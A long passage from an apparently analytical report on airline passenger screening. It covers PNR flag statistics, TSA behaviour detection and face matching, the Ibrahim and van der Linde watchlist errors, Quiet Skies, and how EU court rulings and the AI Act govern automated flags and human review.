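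German reviewers therefore spend most of their time checking identity, for example whether a passenger is the man in the police database or only shares his name. A date of birth often settles this. Deciding whether an unusual route makes someone a likely courier is much harder, and the statistics do not show how many of the 4,615 pattern cases reviewers rejected. If other member states resemble Germany, the Commission's figure of four flags in five mostly reflects name matching and is little evidence of how reviewers treat predictions.

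Germany also publishes some outcomes. In 2025 officers met the passenger and confirmed that they were the person sought in 12,819 cases. The listings called for a targeted check in 5,408 cases, for finding out where the person was staying in 2,848, for observation or a covert check in 2,549, for arrest in 1,556 and for refusal of entry in 458. When officers execute an arrest warrant at the gate because an airline sent the booking a day earlier, the system is doing what its supporters promised.

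These results come from the watchlist part of the system, though. The government's table covers only people the police had already listed, so it gives no success rate for the patterns. The government also has no analysis of what followed from 76,204 referrals about objects, such as passports reported stolen. These appear to make up about three quarters of everything the German unit passed on, although the government may have counted referrals and cases slightly differently in its answers.

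Belgium's figures come closest to showing how often a forwarded flag leads to action. Its unit sent 4,087 alerts to the authorities in 2025, and 313 of them, about one in 13, led to an arrest or other action. The rest were not necessarily false positives, since the authorities may have wanted only to know that someone had travelled, or the person may never have boarded. But most flags that passed human review in Belgium had no recorded consequence for the traveller, which matters when an official describes such flags as verified.

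Member states also gave the Commission examples of success. In one, a targeting rule flagged a passenger as possibly travelling to a terrorist training camp, and investigators later confirmed that the passenger belonged to a violent extremist organisation. In another, booking data showed that three children were flying out of Europe alone, and the person waiting for them turned out to be a convicted sex offender. These cases show that rules and booking data can find people whom nobody was looking for, but not how often this happens, because the member states chose the examples and did not report how many other passengers matched the same rules. The Commission notes that it is often impossible to separate the contribution of PNR data from that of other evidence in an investigation.

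### Officers who watch behaviour

Software should be compared with officers working without it, and the officers at Sydney did only a little better than chance. The US programme that relied most on human observation has even less evidence to support it. From 2007, TSA stationed trained officers at airports to look for signs of stress, fear or deception in passengers and refer those who showed enough of these signs for extra screening.

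When GAO reviewed the programme in 2013, TSA had spent about $900 million on it. The auditors consulted four research reviews covering more than 400 studies and found that people who judge deception from behaviour do as well as chance or slightly better. A study DHS commissioned to validate the behavioural signs did not establish whether they were valid, because its data were unreliable. Referral rates also varied widely between airports, which suggests that officers interpreted the same signs differently. GAO recommended that TSA limit further funding until it had better evidence. DHS disagreed and defended the programme.

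TSA later shortened its list of signs to 36. In 2017 GAO examined the 178 sources that TSA cited to support the new list and found valid evidence for only eight of the signs. Many of the sources were news articles or opinion pieces. By then TSA was moving its specialist officers back into ordinary screening.

These reviews leave open whether some officers can spot a dangerous passenger, because many of the 400 studies tested whether people could recognise lies in an experiment, where the liar had little to lose. GAO criticised TSA for spending a great deal of money without finding out whether its officers could do it. Like the PIUs, TSA could count referrals and arrests, but it had no count of the dangerous passengers its officers had watched and let pass.

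The reviews also weaken a common defence of automation, because evidence that officers' intuition performs poorly does not show that a secret rule performs well. A rule written from officers' experience may repeat their mistakes. The Sydney study is more persuasive because it included a test of the software as well as criticism of the officers.

### Face matching at the checkpoint

Errors are easier to measure in identity checks than in risk assessment. At many US checkpoints, TSA's CAT-2 machines read the traveller's identity document and compare its photograph with a live picture. In a DHS test, CAT-2 matched volunteers who identified as white more than 99 percent of the time and those who identified as Black 98 percent of the time, according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology. Nextgov reported the result in *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025).

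The description is fair, but the gap is proportionally larger when measured by failures. The machine would fail to match fewer than 10,000 of every million white travellers and about 20,000 of every million Black travellers, so Black travellers would need a manual check at least twice as often. A prototype for PreCheck, TSA's expedited lane, performed worse. Its camera first had to detect a face, which it did between 88 and 97 percent of the time, and less often for volunteers with darker skin.

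A test of this kind mainly shows how often the machine recognises honest people. For security, it matters more how often the machine accepts someone with a forged document or another person's, and how the officer beside it reacts. The DHS inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, investigated this in an audit in which testers went covertly through airport checkpoints to see whether equipment, procedures and staff would detect fraudulent identification. Biometric Update's *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access to passenger ID* reports on the audit, whose public summary is dated 15 September 2026.

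This is the right experiment because it can count the misses that ordinary records leave out, and the officers do not know they are being tested. But the results are classified or otherwise withheld, so outsiders cannot tell whether the machines catch most impostors or hardly any. The public knows only that this part of the audit produced three findings and six recommendations, that TSA accepted five and rejected one, and that TSA and the inspector general have not agreed on a remedy for two of them. The reason for secrecy is obvious, since publishing a high miss rate would encourage people with forged documents.

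The findings that the inspector general published concern the handling of data. CAT-2 normally deletes a traveller's pictures within seconds, and the auditors found that this worked. However, a contractor that repaired and upgraded the machines could copy images of passports and driving licences without TSA's knowledge. TSA did not track such copying and could not confirm that the contractor had deleted the copies properly. The summary does not mention any misuse or give the number of passengers affected. In *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Cope and Ladun (2026) emphasise the inspector general's phrase "significant weakness". The phrase refers to privacy, not to the machines' accuracy.

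The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes, had anticipated part of this problem in a 2025 report, which Biometric Update also describes. Its staff counted more than 2,100 of the machines at over 250 airports and called the routine comparison a "nearly ideal case of data protection" because the pictures are deleted so quickly. They still recommended clearer policies, access logs and audits, and noted that DHS had not yet carried out a privacy compliance review of the programme.

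Deleting the pictures immediately protects travellers but also destroys the evidence needed to check whether a match was correct. TSA therefore makes an exception for tests, in which selected machines can keep the data for 24 hours and government researchers can keep part of it, including facial images, for up to two years. An agency that never kept any pictures would have to rely on volunteers and covert testers to measure its errors. The contractor's copying differed from these tests because nobody at TSA had planned it or could say what had happened to the images.

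### Refusals in the Entry/Exit System

The EU's Entry/Exit System for short-stay visitors became fully operational on 10 April 2026. Shortly before then, The Brussels Times reported that the system had recorded more than 45 million crossings and over 24,000 refusals of entry. Pavithran's *Schengen travel update* gives the totals when full operation began as more than 52 million crossings and more than 27,000 refusals, about 700 of them on security grounds. That is about one refusal per 1,900 crossings and one security refusal per 74,000.

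The refusal rate, whether low or high, does not measure how precise the system is or how good it is at finding dangerous people. Each refusal is an official's decision, and wrongly turning away a genuine tourist adds as much to the total as turning away a smuggler. Nobody knows how many people should have been refused and were not. The denominator is also unhelpful because it includes departures as well as arrivals and can count the same visitor several times.

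Many refusals have little to do with prediction. The European Commission's listed reasons include expired or fraudulent documents and insufficient justification for the visit. Officers already refused people on such grounds when they stamped passports, so the total does not show how many refusals the new system added. Measuring its effect would require comparing similar border posts with and without it during the gradual introduction, and checking a sample of refusals to see whether they were justified.

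The system can recognise a person who uses different identities. In Romania, biometric checks revealed that a traveller was using two identities with separate documents, and further inquiries showed that member states had refused this person entry three times. An officer who compared only names and passport numbers might well have missed the connection. But the system also shows each refusal to officers in the other participating countries, so the total number of refusals can include second refusals that follow from the first.

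## Individual travellers whose flags came to light

A few individual cases show how one doubtful record passes from one database to another, which totals such as the refusals in the Entry/Exit System cannot show. Rahinah Ibrahim was on a US watchlist because an official filled in a form wrongly, and Dutch police classified Frank van der Linde under "terrorism" because their software offered no better category. TSA's Quiet Skies programme selected people who matched a rule. TSA has also begun helping immigration officers to use data that airlines supply for aviation security, so even an accurate record may now lead to an arrest. None of these cases is known to involve a predictive model.

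### Rahinah Ibrahim and the form

In November 2004 an FBI agent in San Jose nominated Ibrahim, a Malaysian architect studying for a doctorate at Stanford University, for several watchlists. The form listed six databases, and he was supposed to tick the ones she should be kept out of. Instead, he ticked the ones he wanted her added to. These details come from the January 2014 trial judgment and from *Ibrahim v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2019), a Ninth Circuit appeal ruling on her lawyers' fees.

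| Database | Did the agent want her in it? | Did he tick it? | Effect of the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | No | No | Listed |
| IBIS (border inspection) | No | No | Listed |
| Selectee List | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| CLASS (visas) | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| TUSCAN (shared with Canada) | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| TACTICS (shared with Australia) | Yes | Yes | Not listed |

The form's design made such a mistake more serious. An agent who carelessly ticked nothing would have put the person in every appropriate database, which was the harshest result.

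The FBI's reason for being interested in Ibrahim remains unknown. The agent interviewed her that December about her research, her husband, her involvement in the Muslim community and Jemaah Islamiyah, a designated terrorist organisation. She belonged to a professional association with a similar name, Jemaah Islah Malaysia, but the trial judge declined to find that the agent had confused the two. The judge thought it plausible that the FBI had interviewed her because of her origins and religion, but did not rule on her discrimination claim. At trial the government conceded that she had never been a threat to national security.

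On 2 January 2005 Ibrahim arrived at San Francisco airport to fly to a conference in Hawaii. She was recovering from surgery and needed a wheelchair. Airline staff found her name on the No Fly List and called the police, who handcuffed her and held her for about two hours without explaining why. The centre that manages the terrorist database soon decided she did not belong on the No Fly List, and an official told her her name had been removed. She flew the next day with SSSS on her boarding pass, because she was still in the main database and on the Selectee List.

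### A correction that did not reach every copy

A State Department official working through a stack of visas to revoke, including Ibrahim's, wrote to a colleague that the cases contained "virtually no derogatory information". He had no time to telephone every agent to ask why the FBI had opened each investigation, so he treated the existence of an investigation as sufficient reason to revoke a visa. The department revoked Ibrahim's on 31 January. Another official described the approach as "revoke first and resolve the issues later" and guessed that she would probably qualify for a new visa.

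The State Department then entered a warning in CLASS, its visa database, that Ibrahim might be inadmissible on terrorism grounds, so a question the FBI had not answered became a reason to refuse her a visa. A consular officer who saw the warning could easily have taken it for a second agency's independent judgement. The warning did not result from the wrongly ticked boxes, since the agent had wanted her in CLASS all along. Ibrahim's later troubles therefore came partly from a poorly supported suspicion that officials passed on without examining.

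In March 2005 she tried to fly back from Kuala Lumpur to see a sick supervisor. One ticketing agent told her to wait for clearance from the US embassy, and another told her that a note by her name called for her arrest. She asked TSA to review her records. TSA replied almost a year later that it had corrected any records that needed it, but did not tell her whether any had. The staff who handle such requests review existing files and may contact the agency that listed the person, but they do not carry out a new investigation.

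Meanwhile, officials moved her on and off lists. In December 2005 they took her off the Selectee List but at about the same time added her to the databases shared with Canada and Australia. The government has never explained why. In February 2006 an official asked for her removal from every list because she had no link to terrorism. Officials removed her from the main database that September, restored her the following March and removed her again in May. In October 2009 they listed her again under a secret exception to the usual standard of reasonable suspicion, and that entry went to CLASS and a border database. Two months later a consular officer refused her a visa and wrote "(Terrorist)" on the form.

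The central database exports its entries to other agencies' databases, and deleting the original does not automatically delete the copies. The trial judge compared this to a bad credit report that never goes away. He ordered the agencies to search each of their databases, remove the 2004 designations or mark them as wrong, and confirm under oath that they had done so. His order did not remove the 2009 listing, and by the 2019 ruling she had still not been able to return to the United States.

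Most of this came to light only because Ibrahim sued in January 2006. She had to win two appeals before a court would hear all the parts of her case that went to trial. Her lawyers learned her watchlist history in May 2013. That September they questioned the FBI agent, who discovered only then that he had filled in the form backwards. The exception to the usual standard became public in April 2014, when the court released the full judgment after a three-month delay, as her lawyers, McManis Faulkner, announced in *Unsealed Decision in Nation's First "No-Fly List" Trial* (2014).

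On the first day of the trial, her daughter, a US citizen who was due to testify, could not board her flight in Kuala Lumpur. The lawyers at first blamed the No Fly List, but a later hearing found that CBP's targeting centre had matched the daughter to a record meant to help officials decide whether a foreigner may enter the country, a test that does not apply to citizens. Officers noticed within six minutes that she appeared to be American, but the airline's data did not include her citizenship, so they asked for an identity check. The resulting email to the airline had the words "possible no board request" in its subject line. Officials corrected the record the next day.

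### Frank van der Linde and the missing category

Van der Linde campaigns in the Netherlands against racism, homelessness and cruelty to animals, often protesting alone. According to heise online's *38C3*, Dutch police registered him in 2018 under their programme on counter-terrorism, extremism and radicalisation, with a code for extreme left-wing activists. His own conference slides, *Police 2.0* (van der Linde, 2024), date the registration to 2017.

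In 2018 the police sent messages about him to Germany's federal police and Europol, the EU police agency. They used SIENA, Europol's secure messaging system, which requires the sender to choose a type of crime. They chose "terrorism". In Politie Amsterdam's *Besluit afwijzen rectificatie ‘cirme area terrorism’* (2023), a letter refusing to correct the messages, the police explained that the other options, such as drug trafficking and money laundering, fitted him even less well. The first message described him as a well-known left-wing activist, and some of the messages carried a project code that covers all forms of extremism. The police argued that recipients could therefore see that he was not a terrorist.

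That argument is reasonable if someone reads the whole message, but not if an official sees only the category or software sorts messages by it. Heise reports that his data also went to Interpol because of the terrorism label, and that Interpol judged the record irrelevant and deleted it.

Van der Linde's slides also show an alert from the Amsterdam prosecutor's office, dated 2019 to 2021, with the instruction "Collect Data Discreetly". It appears in the slides as an Interpol notice. Dutch police can place alerts through Interpol or in the Schengen Information System, a shared European database, with instructions for foreign officers who meet the person. An officer who followed this instruction would not have told van der Linde about the alert.

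In March 2020, while the alert was apparently in force, officers questioned him at Schiphol. According to press reports, he later learned that passenger data had alerted them. Neither the police letter nor the slides show which record caused the flag. Software most likely matched his name with an alert, as it does in most of the cases that German reviewers see. The Dutch Passenger Information Unit or the border police's Targeting Centre Borders could have run this check. According to the Royal Netherlands Marechaussee's *Passenger data*, the centre processes advance passenger data for flights from outside the EU and the Schengen area.

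Human review at the unit would have helped him little. Dutch law barred its staff from looking in police systems to check or supplement a match, so an analyst could confirm that the passenger was Frank van der Linde, but not whether the police had good reason to link him with terrorism.

The booking data can be wrong too. Lighthouse Reports' *Computer says no fly* describes an unnamed Dutch activist whose passenger records included flights he had never taken and omitted some he had. The investigation also covers companies that sell predictive software for screening travellers. The chief data scientist at one of them, the Swiss firm Travizory, called its algorithms "black boxes". A model trained on records like the activist's could learn from flights the passenger never took. But this risk applies to a different kind of system, and nothing suggests that such a model flagged van der Linde.

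No single office could correct everything:

- The police refused to change the label because they do not run SIENA and considered "terrorism" the closest option. Since they had corrected nothing, they saw no need to notify the recipients. The lawyer who signed the refusal had also represented the police in a related court case.
- Dutch courts have held that the right to correct police files covers facts, but not the impressions, opinions or conclusions of the police. A person can therefore correct a wrong date of birth more easily than the label "extremist".
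- If another country holds a wrongful alert, the Netherlands can ask for its removal but that country decides, as the Dutch counter-terrorism coordinator explained in NCTV (2022).
- The Passenger Information Unit, customs and the border police handle requests only about the data they hold themselves, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Air passenger travel information*. An airline's own booking file is outside their control.

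Van der Linde requested his file in 2018 because a whistleblower had told him that the police held data on him. According to the conference talk he gave with Lori, he found out on 23 October 2019 that the police had linked him to terrorism in messages sent abroad. *Call them crazy*, an article by Statewatch, a civil-liberties group that supports him, counted 70 court appearances in five years. In September 2022 the EU's data-protection supervisor criticised Europol for trying to delete his data when he had asked to see them. Deletion would have removed a harmful record, but also his evidence of what it contained. In 2021 Dutch prosecutors could not reconstruct exactly why his data had gone to Germany, because the documents were no longer available.

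### Quiet Skies and a match without a listing

Quiet Skies could select a traveller whom no agency suspected. Passengers who matched one of its rules could face a more thorough search, and air marshals could observe them during the flight. The public learned of the programme in July 2018 through press reports, including Fortune's *A Newly-Disclosed TSA Surveillance Program Monitors Air Passengers* (2018).

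The passenger at the centre of the later Senate dispute matched because someone on the terrorist watchlist had booked her flight. If that person belonged on the list, every record in her case was accurate. Her name needed no correction, and a redress number would not have helped. She could only wait until the match expired, and her boarding pass would not have shown that air marshals might watch her.

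The surveillance created new records. Papers, Please! (2025) published an extract from one, an air marshal's "After Action Report" on a passenger. A rule match is weak evidence, but a federal officer's report looks more substantial even when it describes nothing unusual. If an agency kept such reports after the match expired, a later official might treat the surveillance as a reason for suspicion. Whether this happened is not publicly known.

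When DHS ended Quiet Skies in June 2025, it called the programme politicised, said it cost about $200 million a year and claimed it had not stopped a single attack. In the Senate dispute, TSA said in its defence that the match was automatic. If that is true, the charge that somebody chose the passenger for her politics is wrong. That would not make the rule a good one, since it would also have flagged someone like Marina.

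The claim about attacks is also weaker than it sounds. Attackers are so rare that even a useful programme might not encounter one for several years. But that rarity also made it hard for TSA to prove the programme's value, and $200 million a year is a lot to spend on something that nobody can evaluate. Since the rules drew on intelligence, a fair test would at least have measured how often the observations produced information that investigators later used.

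### Aviation data and deportation

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), another part of DHS, arrests and deports people who have no right to stay in the United States. It could use Secure Flight to find them, because the program receives the full name and date of birth of every airline passenger, including those on domestic flights who never pass a border officer. A list of people with deportation orders contains the same details, so software can compare the two sets of records without a targeting rule or risk score.

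In January 2026 the official then leading TSA told a House committee that the agency was helping ICE to "check against information" in government systems. According to a law firm's note on Mondaq, TSA stressed that it did not send all passenger data directly to ICE. In July 2026, Figueroa (2026) reported in *How TSA passenger screening became an immigration enforcement tool* on newly released records of a formal agreement between the two agencies. She wrote that the agreement expanded the permitted uses of passenger data and raised new questions about TSA's testimony to Congress.

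The testimony that TSA does not send everything is consistent with very different arrangements. ICE could send TSA the names of people it wants to arrest, and TSA could return only the flights they are booked on. Or TSA could send ICE lists covering part of the travelling public, and ICE could do the matching. The second arrangement would give ICE the travel details of many people it has no reason to look for.

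Evidence about individual arrests is thinner. The Mondaq note mentions immigration lawyers' reports that officers detained or questioned foreigners trying to board domestic flights at several airports. Some had no criminal history and held valid work permits while waiting for decisions on asylum or permanent residence. The lawyers call these reports anecdotal and give no names or total. The reports do not establish that Secure Flight data led officers to these people, since ICE could have learned of their trips another way. An arrest record that mentioned a passenger-data match would be much stronger evidence.

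Most of these travellers would not be false positives in the sense used for watchlists. The software may have found the person ICE wanted, and the dispute would be over whether ICE should detain someone whose application is pending. More accurate matching or a corrected booking would not settle that, though an out-of-date immigration file could still cause a wrongful arrest. The note advises people in this position to consult a lawyer before they fly, so the data sharing may affect travel plans even without an arrest.

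The change of purpose also makes old decisions about Secure Flight more important. Congress and TSA designed its safeguards for passengers whom the system might mistake for terrorists, so a redress number is of little use to someone whose identity is not in doubt. Even if the data are correct, the law may not allow an agency to reuse them in this way.

### Who finds out

One of van der Linde's slides reads, "The only thing unique about my case is that I found out." He cannot know how many people are in his position, but the remark points to a real problem. Known cases alone cannot show how many errors there are, because their number also depends on how likely each error is to come to light. Ten known cases imply about a hundred errors if one in ten becomes public, but about 100,000 if one in 10,000 does.

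The errors that become public are also not typical. Courts usually will not hear a complaint about a secret list until something concrete has happened to the traveller, such as being refused boarding, so lawsuits tend to reveal the more serious errors. Lawsuits also require money and patience. Ibrahim's lawyers worked for years without pay and claimed nearly $294,000 in expenses alone. Statewatch acknowledges that van der Linde is better placed than most people under police surveillance, many of whom have less legal help or could face deportation if they drew attention to themselves. Leaks tend to involve cases that embarrass somebody powerful. A tourist who loses an hour at the airport because of the same kind of error will probably never learn why.

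This bias limits what the cases can show about how often such errors happen, and measuring that requires another method. A single well-documented case is still enough to establish that a correction can fail to reach the copies, or that a mandatory field can result in a terrorism entry for an activist.

An official investigator has a better chance of finding out how often entries are wrong, because he does not have to wait for someone to sue. In February 2024 the Dutch National Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the government's counter-terrorism registrations and alerts and their effects on citizens. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Brief van de minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2024) records that he published it that November as *Blind vertrouwen?* ("Blind trust?"). To estimate an error rate, an investigator would have to draw files at random, including those of people who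 had never complained, and check each entry against the evidence behind it. He would then have to trace the wrong entries to every database that had received a copy.

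## What the law says about who decides and what must be explained

The leading European judgment on passenger data began with a case brought by the Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human-rights group. In July 2017 the group asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to annul the law that put the PNR Directive into effect there, as *A Challenge to Systematic and Undifferentiated Data Collection Through Strategic Litigation* explains. Belgian law lets associations challenge a statute without presenting anyone it has harmed. This suits challenges to a secret system, because the group did not have to find a passenger who could prove that software had picked him out. The Belgian judges referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which answered in June 2022.

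### What the EU's highest court allowed

In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU upheld the directive but interpreted it so narrowly that one commentary on the ruling is titled *A Directive altered beyond recognition*. The court described the system as "continuous, untargeted and systematic" surveillance that seriously interferes with privacy. It accepted the system because fighting terrorism and serious crime can justify even a serious interference, as long as authorities do only what is strictly necessary.

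How much assessment is necessary depends on the flight. PIUs may assess everyone who flies into or out of the EU, since exempting certain passengers or places of origin would show offenders how to avoid the check. A government may cover all flights between member states only while it faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. Its decision to do so must have a time limit, and a court or independent body must be able to review it. Without such a threat, the government must choose particular routes, travel patterns or airports where specific indications justify it. Nearly all member states had extended collection to flights within the EU, so this part of the ruling required a large change in practice.

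Some governments looked for a way to keep the wider coverage. A later discussion paper by the Council of the EU suggested "filtering" all passengers on these flights against alerts and keeping data only on people whom the authorities were already seeking. This is hard to reconcile with the judgment, because the CJEU limited the transfer and processing of the data as well as their storage, and a filter cannot work unless airlines send everyone's data. The proposal also relied on feedback from the authorities to remove false positives, although staff in some member states had told the Commission that they received little feedback.

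The CJEU also held that a PNR transfer may include only the passenger's own contact details, not those of someone who made the booking for them. If the airline had followed this for Marina's flight to Lisbon, the Portuguese PIU would not have received the organiser's telephone number, and no rule could have matched it. However, an airline may not know whose number it has, and this interpretation of the directive does not govern what airlines send to CBP.

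PIUs may compare bookings only with databases of people and objects that authorities are seeking or have placed under alert. The judges rejected a wider reading because it would have allowed data mining in police and intelligence files. Authorities must also have objective and non-discriminatory grounds for entering someone in these databases. A person like Frank van der Linde could argue that the alert behind his stop lacked such grounds, but he would first have to find out which alert it was.

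Officials must also fix targeting rules in advance and aim them at people whom they could reasonably suspect of terrorism or serious crime. The rules must take account of circumstances that suggest innocence as well as those that suggest guilt, so a rule for drug couriers might have to make allowance for group bookings. Neutral wording does not make a rule lawful if the rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, so a PIU could break the law by selecting a route used mainly by one minority, even if it never mentioned ethnicity.

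Fixing the rules in advance excludes machine learning that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. The judges reasoned that it might be impossible to find out why such software had flagged a passenger, which could make the human review pointless and deprive the passenger of an effective remedy.

It is less clear whether a PIU may use machine learning to develop a rule. For example, software might derive a formula with 40 weights from past smuggling cases, which an official then approves and freezes. The formula no longer changes by itself, so it seems to satisfy the CJEU's wording. Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, calls that wording ambiguous but takes it to mean that machine learning could set criteria only under very strict conditions. The judges' concern about remedies supports this reading, because a frozen formula that no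 official can explain is as difficult to challenge as one that keeps changing.

### Whether a traveller can contest a flag

The CJEU set different requirements for before and during a lawsuit. While the police or border authorities are handling a case, the traveller must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, so that she can decide whether to go to court, but she need not see the criteria. If she sues, the judges must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs apply them. The traveller must be able to do so too, unless there is a threat to state security.

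Suppose the analyst in Lisbon had sent Marina's match to the police, and they had questioned her about drugs. She could not judge whether to sue if they told her only that "the system assesses travel patterns", but if they showed her the exact rule, she could tell others how to avoid it. They could explain that the rule flags combinations of booking time, route and length of stay that are common among couriers, and that an analyst had found no innocent explanation. Marina could reply that the analyst had overlooked a trade fair and eleven colleagues on the same booking. An explanation that doesn't reveal the exact rule could therefore be enough for her to challenge a mistake about her own trip.

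It would be less useful if her complaint concerned the rule itself. To show that the rule disadvantages an ethnic minority, she would need to know how often it flags members of that minority and how often it flags others. She could probably obtain those figures only after starting a lawsuit, so she would have to pay a lawyer before knowing whether she had a case. Most flagged travellers lose an hour or less, which seldom justifies that expense. The directive's ban on purely automated decisions also applies only when someone is affected "significantly", and a court might doubt that a short interview meets that test.

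Marina would also have to know that she had been flagged, and a stop at the airport can look like an ordinary check. The authority that acts on the match has the duty to explain, but the PIU may have sent it only a request to check her. The CJEU dealt with a similar problem in *Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2020), where one state had refused visas because another objected. It held that the refusing state must name the objecting state and give the specific ground for refusal. The court cited that case in its PNR ruling, which suggests that the police could not simply answer that another agency has the reason.

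The exception for state security could cover many terrorism cases. For this exception, the judges relied on *ZZ* (2013), about a man whom Britain had refused entry on security grounds. The CJEU held that he must be told at least the essence of those grounds, even if the state could withhold the evidence. A traveller flagged for terrorism might therefore still get a short explanation, but probably only after going to court.

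Other safeguards do not depend on the traveller. PIUs must document their automated and human assessments, and their data-protection officers must have access to the criteria and databases. National supervisory authorities can inspect these as well. An inspector could compare how often a rule flags different groups, which a single passenger cannot do. For most people flagged wrongly, such oversight is probably the more realistic protection, although it does not explain their own cases to them.

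### Whether human review is a cure

The CJEU knew that most automated hits were wrong. Citing the Commission's figures, it said that reviewers had rejected at least five out of six in 2018 and 2019, though that fraction is slightly too high for 2019. The judges considered that these errors make the system less suitable for fighting crime, but not unsuitable. They held that its suitability essentially depends on whether the human review works properly.

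Wernick and colleagues object that this treats review as a solution but ignores the base rate. They point out that the base-rate problem would remain even if a rule were free of bias, and argue that the CJEU's safeguards therefore rest on a "legal fiction".

Part of this criticism is justified. The judges blamed the errors on unverified booking data and the use of predetermined criteria. An agency can improve both, but offenders would be just as rare even if every booking were accurate. The judgment also sets no limit on the number of innocent travellers whom a PIU may flag or pass on to the police.

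However, the CJEU also set conditions for the human review. A reviewer may forward a match only if there are grounds for reasonable suspicion. Member states must ensure that reviewers have objective criteria for deciding this, so that they treat similar cases alike. Officials must learn from false positives when they revise the rules, and the police must prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the software's. With proper records, a judge could later ask what made the reviewer suspicious apart from the match.

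Requiring reasonable suspicion could partly address the base-rate problem, although the judges did not present it that way. If only one match in a thousand is correct, a match alone can hardly justify suspecting anyone, so the analyst has to find further information. How much the requirement helps depends on how strictly PIUs apply it. Outsiders cannot check this, because the published statistics give the number of matches passed on but not the grounds for passing them on.

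The CJEU also expects reviewers to exclude discriminatory results, but the experiment on hiring and lending advice suggested that individual review is poorly suited to this task. *Artificial intelligence at EU borders* (Dumbrava, 2021), a research paper for the European Parliament, had already warned that human review and a right to explanation might not be enough to protect against such risks.

### When a score is itself the decision

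These safeguards assume that the software advises and a person decides. In *When Is a Decision Automated*, Palmiotto (2024) argues that legal definitions of automated decisions do not fit the many systems that assist officials rather than replace them. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by counting partly automated decisions as automated. Their definition describes border control well but is too broad for a legal test, because it treats an officer who follows every flag the same as one who only glances at them.

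The CJEU set a narrower test in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, 2023), a credit dispute under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general privacy law. With limited exceptions, the GDPR bars companies and authorities from making significant decisions about people solely by automated means. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA to explain the score, it described its method in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret, and said the lender had made the decision. The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the lender might be unable to explain the score, while the agency that could explain it would have no duty to do so.

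In passenger screening, too, one organisation calculates the risk and another acts on it. If officers send every passenger with a certain flag to secondary inspection, as with CBP's mandatory lookouts, the flag is in effect the decision. A PIU analyst who rejects four out of five flags does not draw strongly on the software. Under this test, an officer's formal authority to disagree would matter less than how often the officer actually disagrees, which an agency can measure.

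In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the CJEU went on to consider what kind of explanation people can demand. A mobile-phone company had refused a woman a contract for ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The CJEU held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the assessment had used her data to reach its result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but it might be sufficient to tell her how different data would have changed the result. If the credit agency claims a trade secret, it must show the protected information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much she may see.

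For Marina's trip to New York, an explanation of this kind might be that she would not have matched if the booking had contained her own telephone number. She could understand that single sentence without knowing how the software works, and could correct the problem on her next trip, but a smuggler could use the same kind of explanation to avoid a match.

Both judgments concern general data-protection law, and neither gives a passenger these rights against a PIU or the police. The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 governs police processing. It also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so a court might apply the reasoning in *SCHUFA*. But as Wernick and colleagues point out, the directive allows states to restrict people's access to their data for reasons such as public security, which makes an explanation like the one in the Austrian case much less certain. Immigration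 checks that are not police work generally fall under the GDPR, so the two judgments could matter more for ETIAS. The ETIAS regulation already requires a human decision before a refusal, but a national official who almost always followed the screening rules would raise the same question as the lender in *SCHUFA*.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes many police profiling systems as high-risk, along with AI that border authorities use to assess whether a traveller poses a risk. Developers must test and document these systems. Trained people must be able to overrule the output and must remain aware of automation bias. Anyone significantly affected by a resulting decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless another law restricts this right.

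Much of today's passenger screening may fall outside the act. The available evidence suggests that written rules and database comparisons produce most flags, and according to the act's preamble, software that only carries out rules written entirely by people is not AI. A PIU's rule about late bookings, for example, would probably not count as AI. A traveller flagged by such a rule would then have fewer rights under the act than one flagged by a predictive model, although the rule and the model may be equally secret.

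Since February 2025, the act has banned AI that relies solely on a person's profile to predict whether they will commit a crime. A model that ranked passengers with no record as likely drug couriers might fall under this ban. Human review afterwards would not necessarily make the model lawful, because the ban concerns what the prediction is based on and not only who acts on it. The act exempts AI that supports a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime, but the file of a passenger whom nobody suspected before the model flagged her contains no such facts.

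The act also allows police to use AI that learns from data, whereas the CJEU excluded self-learning criteria for PNR. Wernick and colleagues think the CJEU's limits may prevail, since the act leaves EU data-protection law and fundamental rights in place. They also criticise the act's accuracy requirements as vague. A developer has to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which could still allow a great many false positives.

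The confidentiality rules limit what outsiders can learn. Authorities register high-risk police and border systems in a non-public part of an EU database, and supervisors must keep any sensitive details they receive confidential. Secrecy about exact criteria is understandable, but it is harder to see why the public should not know that a system exists, what it is for and how often it is wrong.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amendment known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, a few days before the main rules on high-risk systems would have taken effect. The table shows the new dates. The first comes from a law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and the other two from the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

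| Systems | Date for compliance |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for migration | 2 December 2027 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | August 2030 |
| AI components of the EU's large databases | 31 December 2030 |

The large databases include the Schengen Information System, the Entry/Exit System and ETIAS. An AI component in one of them could therefore assess travellers for years before it has to meet the act's requirements. A PIU's own software is a national system outside this group, so if it counts as AI, one of the two earlier dates would apply.

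### Redress in the United States

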